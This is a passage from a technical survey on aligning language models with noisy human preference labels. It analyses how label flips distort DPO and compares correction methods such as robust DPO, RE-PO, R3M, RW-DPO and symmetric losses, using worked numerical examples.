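*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers some evidence that the logistic loss can cope with many contradictory labels. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to supply the "true" rewards. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them into 300 pairs per prompt. They labelled all 300,000 pairs twice, once by always favouring the response with the higher reward and once with the Bradley-Terry draws described earlier, a third of which contradict the first set of labels.

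Next, the researchers trained smaller reward models with the logistic loss on between 600 and 300,000 labels, and used them for best-of-$N$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average true reward at any $N$. With both noiseless and noisy labels, this peak grew approximately as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. For reward models with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. The paper's theory also predicts the same growth rate with and without noise, which affects only the constant multiplying $\sqrt{\log M}$.

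These percentages show only that the curve keeps its shape; noisy labels could still lead to worse responses. The paper gives a hypothesis that more labels are needed for the noise to average out, but no estimate of how many more. The number could be large because $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 labels raises it by about 11%.

A bigger limitation is that the noise matched the logistic loss's assumptions exactly in both shape and scale. The experiment supports the view that ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness does little damage when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't test the effect of unknown noise.

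### Same order, different policy

Outperforming the reference policy is a weak standard. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 10, 9 and 0. Learned rewards of 10, 1 and 0 keep the same order but treat B as nearly as bad as C. The table compares the best policy for each set of rewards within a KL budget of 0.3.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
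|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.33 |
| Best for the learned reward (10, 1, 0) | 71% | 16% | 13% | 8.53 |
| Best for the true reward (10, 9, 0) | 55% | 41% | 3% | 9.28 |

The learned reward improves on the reference policy, as the theorem guarantees, but loses a quarter of the possible gain. It also makes the model give the useless response about four times as often as it should. Adjusting $\beta$ can't fix this, because both policies use the same KL budget. The claim that developers need only the order therefore holds for best-of-N sampling but not for training with a KL penalty.

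Ranking responses correctly also does little to ensure that reinforcement learning makes fast progress. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the training signal is weak when the learned reward has low variance across the responses that a policy currently produces. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. In a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable parameter, training with a reward model that ranks perfectly can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises the true reward faster. Developers often normalize rewards before training, which removes a common scale but doesn't separate responses whose rewards have been squeezed together relative to the rest. This result concerns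 policy-gradient training, so it doesn't apply directly to DPO.

### When no reward fits the preferences

Flips alone break the Bradley-Terry model's rule that log-odds add up. With true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C, a noise scale of 1 and 20% flips, the log-odds are 0.57 for A over B and 1.39 for B over C. The log-odds for A over C should be their sum, 1.96, but are 1.39. Most annotators agree with the true order on every pair, yet no set of Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces their preference probabilities.

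Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what this does to DPO. Writing $f^*(y,y')$ for the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$, they define the *triangle-curl* as the average squared discrepancy over three independently drawn responses:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

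It is zero exactly when some reward function fits the preferences through the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, DPO's loss stays above the loss of an ideal predictor that can assign any probability to each pair. For a model with enough capacity, the smallest achievable excess satisfies

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

The lower bound requires all actual and predicted probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Under that condition, neither a larger model nor more labels can remove the excess.

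However, a higher loss need not mean a worse ranking. Wills and colleagues also study accuracy, which measures how often training shifts the odds between two responses towards the one an annotator prefers. They prove that accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. There is no matching lower bound, so the shortfall can be zero despite excess loss, as in the flip example. High accuracy does not guarantee better responses either, because both responses in a pair can become less likely even as the odds between them shift towards the preferred one.

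The ranking does sometimes fail. In Xing's example from the previous section, the majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit places the middle response above the best one. If the three responses are equally likely, the bound on the drop in accuracy is 27 percentage points, and the actual drop is about 4.

The same example contradicts a second theorem by Nishimori and colleagues, which covers a broad class of losses including the logistic. According to that theorem, minimizing such a loss gives the correct order whenever the majority is right about every pair and every pair can appear in the data. The proof assumes that a single reward function can minimize the loss on all pairs at once, which no reward function can do in Xing's example.

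### How much the distortion costs

Defenders of the logistic loss can reply that realistic noise may produce a learned reward much less distorted than the one in the table. For the same three responses, with a noise scale of 1, 20% flips and unlimited labels on every pair, the logistic loss learns rewards of about 1.61, 1.19 and 0. The true rewards are 10, 9 and 0, but most of the difference is a common scale factor, which doesn't affect the policy when the KL budget is fixed. With a budget of 0.3, the resulting policy gives A 63% of the time, B 32% and C 5%. Its average true reward is 9.21, which is over 97% of the gain possible within that budget.

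The fit is also a sensible compromise when no reward function is exactly right. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the logistic loss selects the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in average KL divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data count more in this average, so the developer can partly control the errors by choosing which responses to compare.

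When noise varies from pair to pair, the labels generally show only the signs of the reward gaps. Kallus, who proposes methods that leave the link unspecified, also concedes that training a policy to match those signs is "of course still valuable", even though it can lead to a different policy from the one that is optimal under the true rewards. DPO does roughly this, with the logistic loss as a smooth substitute for counting wrong signs.

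This defence is strongest when annotators share a noise scale. A KL budget sets a single $\beta$, which can't correct for a scale that varies between prompts. The results about order also assume unlimited labels, whereas a typical dataset has only one label per pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation of their own guarantee.

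## The view that the noise should be estimated and corrected

Flips distort DPO in a predictable way. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 1 and 20% flips, the recorded labels favour the better response 64% of the time instead of 73%, so DPO learns a margin of 0.57 instead of 1. A developer who knew the flip rate could calculate the original 73% from the recorded 64%. Several training methods build this calculation into the loss. They keep the Bradley-Terry model for what annotators prefer and treat flips as a separate process on top of it. The flip rate is the unknown, either for the whole dataset or for each pair.

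### One flip rate for the whole dataset

The simplest correction is to hedge. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a label with margin $m$. *Conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected that the average of this loss over the flips is not the loss on clean labels. Their *robust DPO* subtracts the reversed term and rescales:

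$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The proof that this has the right average is short. A clean label with margin $m$ keeps that margin with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and turns up with margin $-m$ otherwise. The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, which leaves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(m) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(-m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m).$$

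With 20% of labels flipped and a margin of 1, the robust loss is about −0.02 on a clean label and 1.65 on a flipped one. The average of the two losses, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.31, which is the DPO loss on the clean label.

Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, both losses are just the DPO loss plus a straight line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

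The two corrections move the margin in opposite directions. Conservative DPO penalizes large margins, and at a 20% flip rate no single label can push its margin past 1.39. This protects against overfitting but doesn't undo the flips, which have already shrunk the margins. In the opening example, where the right margin is 1 and DPO learns 0.57, conservative DPO learns 0.34. Robust DPO learns 1, given unlimited labels. But its loss on a single label keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, and only contrary labels on the same pair or similar ones keep the margin from growing. When each pair has one label, the margin is limited only by what the model generalizes from other pairs.

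The division by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss the right average. It doesn't change which policy minimizes the loss, but it does show what flips cost. The gap between the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse is $m/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the standard deviation that flips add is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|.$$

At a margin of 1 this is 0.67 with 20% flips and 2.4 with 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, where the bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it the same takes about 2.8 times as many labels with 20% flips as with none, and 25 times as many with 40%.

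All of this assumes that the developer knows $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues say so, and tune the rate by cross-validation in practice. Suppose the developer assumes a rate $e$ and the recorded labels favour a response with probability $q$. Robust DPO then learns the margin that corresponds to a preference probability of

$$\hat p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

If the true noise rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, a pair that should have a margin of 1 gets 0.72, which is still closer than DPO's 0.57. Overestimating is worse. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the same pair gets 1.44, and for any pair with a reward gap above about 1.9, the formula gives a probability greater than 1. No margin can match that, so training keeps increasing the margin for as long as it runs.

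### The flip rate inside the likelihood

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the prediction instead of the loss. Their reward-model loss and their DPO loss have the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unb}}(m) = -\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Up to a constant, this is $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)\big]$, the ordinary likelihood of the recorded label when some labels are flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this likelihood in 2024 as biased, because its average over the flips isn't the clean loss. But its minimum is at the correct $m$ if the assumed flip rate is correct, and Wang and colleagues call it unbiased in this sense.

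The losses behave very differently on labels that contradict the model's predictions. The table gives the gradient weight, which is how strongly one label pushes its margin up, when 20% of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Margin −5 | Margin −1 | Margin 1 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
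| Unbiased DPO | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to the labels most likely to be wrong and relies on other labels to cancel out their effect, while Unbiased DPO gives them almost no weight. When each pair has only one label, Unbiased DPO seems safer, provided that the model is right when it strongly contradicts a label.

Wang and colleagues tune $a$ because the flip rate is unobserved, and they prove that setting $a$ too high does no harm. The proof assumes that, before any flips, annotators always choose the better response. The right margin is then infinite, so an overestimate can't make the learned margin too large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right margin is finite and an overestimate can exaggerate it. If there are no flips and the developer assumes 20%, a pair with a gap of 1 gets a margin of about 2, and every pair with a gap above 1.39 gets an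 infinite one. Since $\hat p$ is the same for this loss as for robust DPO, a wrong guess has the same effect on both when labels are unlimited. Wang and colleagues count tolerance of overestimates as an advantage over robust DPO, but any such advantage has to come from how the loss behaves during training.

### Different rates for different labels

A common flip rate can't identify which labels are wrong. For that, a method has to compare each label with what the model predicts. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, do this with expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting a model that has hidden quantities. Here the hidden quantity is whether each label is correct. (They later renamed the method, and the version published in 2026 is *RE-PO*.)

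Each annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from that annotator is correct. The algorithm first applies Bayes' rule to get the probability $w$ that a particular label is correct:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = m + \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}.$$

For an annotator with a reliability of 0.8, a label with a margin $m$ of 1 has a probability $w$ of 92% of being correct. This probability is 60% at a margin of −1 and 17% at −3. The policy then trains on the loss $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$, and the annotator's estimated reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels. Both steps repeat on every batch.

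With the DPO loss, the gradient weight in this scheme is $w - \sigma(m)$, the same as in unbiased DPO at a flip rate of $1-\eta_k$. RE-PO is therefore the same correction with a separate, self-adjusting flip rate for each annotator. While an annotator's reliability is above one half, $w$ is always larger than $\sigma(m)$, so a low $w$ shrinks the push towards the recorded label to almost nothing but never reverses it. Cao and colleagues' statement that a low $w$ reverses the direction of training is therefore incorrect for a single label from such an annotator.

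Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting point, unless the true preference is 50-50 on every pair an annotator labels. The theorem requires a perfectly calibrated policy, one whose preference probabilities are already correct. Without such a policy, the labels may not determine the flip rate. For example, a recorded split of 64 to 36 fits a genuine preference of 64% with no flips just as well as a genuine preference of 73% with 20% flips. If the policy can assign any probability to any pair, then every flip rate from zero up to the smallest minority share on any pair fits the data equally well. Choosing among these rates requires a further constraint, such as the Bradley-Terry rule that log-odds add up, which flips violate. That rule doesn't help when a prompt has only one pair, unless the model generalizes across prompts.

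Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate depend on the pair. They model it as a logistic regression,

$$\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2) = \sigma\big(\omega^\top h(x,y_1,y_2) + \omega_0\big),$$

where the features $h$ include the average length of the two responses and the difference in length, how probable the model finds each response, and the size of the margin. Long or convoluted responses are harder to compare, so annotators may slip more often on them. All the features stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the flip rate depends on the pair and not on which response the label favours. The loss is again the likelihood with flips, and training alternates between the flip model and the policy. If the estimated rate for a pair exceeds one half, the label pushes the policy the other way.

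Two theorems support this method. One shows that the policy matches one trained on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. The other shows that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true preferences. Each theorem therefore assumes the result that the other is meant to provide. The experimental setup also favoured the method, because a logistic model on features of this kind chose which labels to flip. Xu and colleagues did make the test harder by giving their flip model only the length features. How well length or any other simple feature predicts real flips is an open question.

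### A separate correction for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, make no assumption about which pairs go wrong, only that few do. Their method, R3M, adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the margin of each label and charges for using it:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \sum_i \big[\ell(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\big].$$

For a fixed policy, the best shift for a label with margin $m_i$ is $\delta_i = \max\{t - m_i,\, 0\}$, where $t = \log(1/\lambda - 1)$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the threshold $t$ is −1.39. Labels with margins above the threshold get no shift, and a label with a margin of −5 gets a shift of 3.6, which raises its margin to the threshold.

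A shifted label has a gradient weight of exactly $\lambda$, so R3M is DPO with each label's gradient weight capped at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a flipped label at a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.99, which is a mild correction. Lowering $\lambda$ strengthens the correction, but below one half, R3M also shifts labels that the model mildly agrees with.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to $(s + K)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $K$ the number of rewards to learn and $n$ the number of labels. This bound goes to zero only if corrupted labels become an ever smaller share of the data. Luo and colleagues object that collecting more preference data doesn't lower the share of wrong labels. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that a shift never lowers the penalized loss, so every shift comes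 out as zero. The estimator in the theorem is then the standard logistic fit, and the guarantee equally supports leaving the loss unchanged when flips are rare.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort labels into three states: clean, flipped, or tied, meaning that the pair gives no clear direction. The method standardizes each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result $z$ gives each state a score:

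$$\log\pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \log\pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \log\pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

The $\pi$'s are initial weights and the $\tau$'s set how sharply the scores respond. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum turns them into weights that add up to 1. The loss then combines DPO on the recorded label, DPO on the reversed label, and a penalty on large margins in either direction for ties. Cho and colleagues are clear that the weights are not calibrated probabilities, and the numbers bear this out. When they flipped 5% of labels, the average weight on the flipped state was 27%, and at 30% flips it was 47%. (The original labels contain some errors of their own, though probably not that many.)

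Subtracting the average margin can make a label count as evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with it. If the average is 1, for example, this happens to a label with a margin of 0.5. The tie state also distinguishes ties from other pairs only weakly. On a dataset where several people judged each pair, its average weight was 8% for unanimous pairs and 10% for pairs that most people called a tie.

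### Reliability weights, step by step

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives every label its own reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label is

$$w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half gives the label no effect, and a weight of 0 treats the label as reversed. Because each pair has only one label, maximizing the likelihood alone would set $w_i$ to 0 wherever the label contradicts the model's ranking, and training would only reinforce the model's existing rankings. RW-DPO therefore penalizes any weight below 1. The penalty rises with $-\log w_i$ at first, then flattens, and stays constant once the weight falls below a *saturation weight* $w_{\text{sat}}$, so completely reversing a label incurs a fixed, finite penalty.

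The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the policy with plain DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Compute the margin of each recorded label and divide it by a robust estimate of the spread of all the margins. The result is $z_i$. Unlike PLC-DPO, the method doesn't subtract the average, so a negative $z_i$ always means that the model contradicts the label.
3. Keep the weight at 1 for every label with $z_i \ge 0$. For the others, let $t_i = \tanh(|z_i|/2)$, which measures the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and set
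$$w_i \leftarrow \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\varpi_i}{1+\varpi_i}\cdot\frac{1+t_i}{2t_i}\right\},$$
where $\varpi_i$ is the slope of the penalty at the current weight. On the first pass, this lowers the weight only if $z_i$ is below $-c$, a cut-off that the developer chooses.
4. Train the policy on the weighted likelihood. Labels with weights below one half now push it in the opposite direction.
5. Return to step 2.

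The weights carry over from one pass to the next, and the penalty is flatter at lower weights, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label keeps falling. With a cut-off of 1, a saturation weight of 0.3 and, for simplicity, $z_i$ fixed at −3, the weight falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24. The next pass sets it to 0 because 0.24 is below the saturation weight. If $z_i$ is fixed at −1.5 instead, the weight settles at about 0.71, and the label keeps some of its influence.

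In simulations that flipped only clear-cut labels, those with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the other labels. It was much less accurate when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 pairs with 10 to 30% random flips. There it flagged around 30% of the flips and 11 to 13% of the unflipped labels, and at best half of its flags were right. They had chosen settings, which their theorems don't cover, that kept flagged weights above one half, so that suspect labels counted for less but were not reversed.

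PLC-DPO did no better than chance on a similar measure in the same experiments, since the share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate. Yet the two methods reached nearly the same win rate, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from softening the training signal in general rather than correcting particular labels.

### What a single label can reveal

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Even Luo and colleagues' ideal test, described earlier, misjudges a label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ when it starts from even odds, where $d$ is the true margin (the reward gap in units of the noise scale). At $d = 2$ this is 12%, or about 2,400 misjudged labels in a dataset of 20,000 such pairs. For large margins the error is close to $e^{-|d|}$, so the test makes about $n e^{-|d|}$ mistakes among $n$ labels. This number falls below one only when the margins exceed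 $\log n$, which is 9.9 for 20,000 labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if every pair's margin is slightly more than $\log n$, all the flips can be recovered with near certainty as $n$ grows. If some fixed share of pairs has margins below a constant, the chance of recovering every flip goes to zero as $n$ grows, whatever the method.

Flips are even harder to identify in close comparisons when the flip rate is 20% instead of even odds. At a margin of 1, a label that contradicts the true order is an ordinary Bradley-Terry draw 60% of the time and a flip 40% of the time, so the best policy is to accept it. The ideal test overturns labels only when the true margin is above 1.39, so it misses every flip below that point. Even at a margin of 2, about a third of the labels it overturns are genuine.

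These undetectable flips still do damage, because only the rate of disagreement on close pairs shows how large the gaps are relative to the noise. On wider pairs, annotators almost always agree, whether the margin is 8 or 12. Flips on close pairs look like extra randomness, which makes every gap seem smaller than it is. Overturning every contrary label on those pairs would instead make the gaps seem too large. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction of preference in a linear model, but not the right scale. The result holds even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, although it requires the typical margin to grow faster than $\log n$.

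### A model that corrects its own labels

The ideal test uses the true margin, but every real method uses the policy's margin, which was learned from the same labels being tested. If the policy has learned a mistake, the method will treat correct labels that contradict it as flipped and reinforce the mistake. Unbiased DPO has the same weakness in a less obvious form, because a label at a margin of −5 has almost no influence even when the label is right and the model is wrong.

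One reply is to delay the correction. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors, so an early policy may be useful for identifying wrong labels. Xu and colleagues fit their flip model to such a policy before the alternating updates begin. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs was 97 to 99% with this warm-up and 77 to 85% without it. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, also starts with plain DPO, then scales its corrections by how decisive the weights are. Without these two precautions, its average win rate against DPO fell from 59% to 49%, which eliminated its advantage. But the policy needs enough training before it is used to correct labels. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the share of RW-DPO's flags that were correct rose from 17–42% after one pass through the data to 24–50% after two.

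Cho and colleagues also tested whether PLC-DPO's flip weight could predict where an independent reward model would disagree with the label, using data without added flips. When they compared a pair that had such a disagreement with a pair that did not, the first had the higher flip weight 78% of the time. They concede that the margin can still be misleading when the policy and the reference policy share a systematic error.

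Luo and colleagues explicitly state the required assumption that the initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction. Random flips usually allow this, because they shrink the margins without favouring any particular mistake. Systematic flips may not, even when they are a minority. Suppose that the more accurate response is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, and that in the other 30% the label is flipped to favour the longer response. Every label then favours the longer response, so DPO learns to prefer length, and there are no contradicting labels for RW-DPO to correct.

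Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, look for a signal other than the labels. They start from the fact that weighting labels shifts the margin DPO learns. If labels for one response have weight $g^+$ and labels for the other have weight $g^-$, the margin becomes

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

In the example with 20% flips, a weight ratio of 1.54 would bring the margin from 0.57 back to 1. A small network chooses the weights, and Qu and colleagues prove that training it on clean labels would lead to the right ratio in an idealized setting. Since clean labels are scarce, they train it for consistency instead. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and reward weights that lead the policy to prefer the same response under both wordings. This penalizes a policy that has memorized individual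 labels, since its preference is likely to change when the prompt is reworded. The proof doesn't cover consistency training, and a policy that always prefers the longer response would pass the consistency check perfectly.

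## The view that the loss should tolerate wrong labels

Most of the corrections in the previous section need a flip rate, which the developer has to guess or estimate with a policy trained on the same labels. Other methods change the loss so that they don't need one. A policy that minimizes such a loss on clean labels also minimizes it on labels with random flips, at any flip rate below one half.

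### Losses that add up to a constant

Write $L(m)$ for any loss on a label with margin $m$, keeping $\ell(m)$ for the logistic loss in DPO. Nishimori and colleagues use losses that are *symmetric*, meaning that the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant:

$$L(m) + L(-m) = K.$$

With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a clean label keeps its margin $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise turns up with margin $-m$. The average loss over the flips is therefore

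$$(1-\varepsilon)L(m) + \varepsilon\big[K - L(m)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

Averaged over a dataset, the loss on noisy labels is the loss on clean labels times a positive number, plus a constant. Both losses therefore rank policies in the same order, and the same policy minimizes both.

The simplest useful example is the *sigmoid loss*, $L(m) = \sigma(-m)$, for which $K = 1$. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.269 for the correct label and 0.731 for the flipped one. With 20% flips, the average is $0.8 \times 0.269 + 0.2 \times 0.731 = 0.361$, which matches the formula's $0.6 \times 0.269 + 0.2$. The logistic loss fails the condition because $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ grows with the margin, from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 5.01 at a margin of 5. Flips therefore penalize large margins, which is why they shrink the margins DPO learns.

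Nishimori and colleagues call their method *SymPO*, for symmetric preference optimization. It differs from DPO only in putting the margin into a symmetric loss. They consider the sigmoid loss, the *ramp loss*, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat on either side, and the *unhinged loss*, $1 - m$. Their proof uses the same correction as robust DPO. For a symmetric loss, that correction only subtracts $\varepsilon K$ and divides by $1-2\varepsilon$. Neither step affects the best policy, so the developer can leave the correction out.

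Flipped labels still increase the amount of data needed by about as much as they do with robust DPO. When 20% of labels are flipped, the difference in loss between two policies shrinks to 60% of its value with clean labels, while the randomness of individual labels stays about the same.

### One-sided errors

Annotators may make one kind of mistake more often than another. Nishimori and colleagues allow an error rate $\varepsilon_1$ for labels whose true winner is response 1 and a different rate $\varepsilon_2$ for labels whose true winner is response 2. Their lemma turns this one-sided noise into symmetric noise by swapping the order of the responses. A swap reverses both the label and the sign of the margin, so it leaves the loss unchanged. If a random half of the pairs swap places, response 1 is the true winner half the time, and both kinds of label have the same overall error rate,

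$$\pi\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of true preferences that favoured response 1 before the swap. In their illustration, $\pi$ is 0.8 and the error rates are 0 and 50%, which makes 10% overall.

The lemma requires a score that changes sign when the responses swap, as any difference between two rewards does. But the proof only averages the error rates over pairs, and each pair keeps its own rate after the swap. For a symmetric loss, the noisy risk (the expected loss on noisy labels) works out as

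$$(1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\times\text{clean risk} \;+\; (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(r_1-r_2)\big] \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The middle term averages to a constant, and is therefore harmless, if the original order of the responses is unrelated to their content. The equivalence therefore holds for annotators who favour the first response they see, if the interface shuffles the responses. If these annotators get 30% of labels wrong when the better response comes second and none when it comes first, the effect is the same as a 15% flip rate.

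Error rates below one half do not guarantee that the majority label is correct when annotators favour a particular source. Suppose response 1 always comes from GPT-4 and response 2 from GPT-3.5, and annotators record every preference for GPT-4 correctly but reverse 40% of their preferences for GPT-3.5. On a prompt where 60% of true preferences favour GPT-3.5, 64% of the labels favour GPT-4 ($0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4$), so the majority is reversed. Nishimori and colleagues give an annotator who always picks GPT-4 as an example of the noise they have in mind. That annotator mislabels 100% of true preferences for GPT-3.5, which exceeds their own limit of 50%, and the labels contain no information about which answer is better.

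### A majority is all the loss can learn

A symmetric loss has the same minimum with and without flipped labels, but for the sigmoid loss that minimum is extreme. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best policy for the sigmoid loss predicts the majority's choice with probability 1 on every pair. If a share $q$ of labels favours a response, the average loss is $q\,\sigma(-m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the policy's margin for that response. When $q$ is above one half, this loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the best margin is infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

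Nishimori and colleagues accept that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size. No loss can avoid this trade-off without outside information, because a recorded 64% preference may be genuine or may be a 73% preference shrunk by flipped labels, as the previous section explained.

Under DPO, finite margins also keep the policy close to the reference policy. The sigmoid loss does not limit the policy this way, so how far it moves depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how much the model generalizes between pairs. The ramp loss stops increasing a margin once it reaches 1, but it uses this same target for close pairs and clear ones.

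Learning only majorities can be an advantage, though, when the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's three-response example, the logistic fit gets the order wrong, but the sigmoid loss is lowest when all three majority preferences have large margins, which only the correct order allows. If training starts from equal rewards, the middle response's reward is at first slightly higher than the best response's. The best response overtakes it once the middle response's margin over the worst has grown to about 1.2 and that pair's influence on training weakens.

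This behaviour depends on the curve flattening out, so the loss cannot be convex. If $L$ is convex, so is $L(-m)$. Symmetry means that $L(-m) = K - L(m)$, so $L$ must also be concave, and therefore a straight line. The unhinged loss is thus the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaling. Its slope is the same at every margin, so it gives every label equal weight and, in Xing's example, still favours the middle response, as the logistic loss does.

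### ROPO

ROPO (robust preference optimization) mixes the two losses and filters the labels. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}}(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the share of the sigmoid loss. Liang and colleagues use $\alpha = 14$ in their main experiments. The factor in front scales the gradient weight so that it peaks at 1. The peak comes near a margin of zero, and for labels that the model strongly contradicts the weight falls to about a quarter.

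They keep some of the logistic loss because it gives softer probabilities, which they suggest could protect minority views, and because it gives more weight to labels that contradict the model, which helps when those labels are right. But this makes the result sensitive to flipped labels again. On a pair with a reward gap of 1 and unlimited labels, the learned margin is about 3.3 without flips and 2.5 with 20% flips, both larger than the true gap. The flips reduce the margin by about a quarter, compared with 43% under DPO, where it falls from 1 to 0.57.

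ROPO derives its filter by minimizing the weighted loss over both the policy and the label weights. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is fixed at a chosen share of the dataset's size. For a given policy, the optimal weights keep the labels with the smallest losses and drop the rest. ROPO alternates between training and filtering. Neither step can increase the objective, so its value converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible value.

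Liang and colleagues argue that the logistic loss is a poor basis for filtering out flipped labels. In one of their examples, 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of true preferences favour the better response. The logistic loss is then guaranteed to be higher on a flipped label than on a clean one only if the policy's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their optimum. For the sigmoid loss, they need only be within 50 points. But for a given policy, the logistic, sigmoid and ROPO losses all sort labels in the same order, because each falls as the margin rises. Any advantage must therefore come from the policy that the loss trains, and training with ROPO does seem to help. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, 60% of the labels in the highest-loss fifth were flipped after training with ROPO, compared with about 34% after training with DPO.

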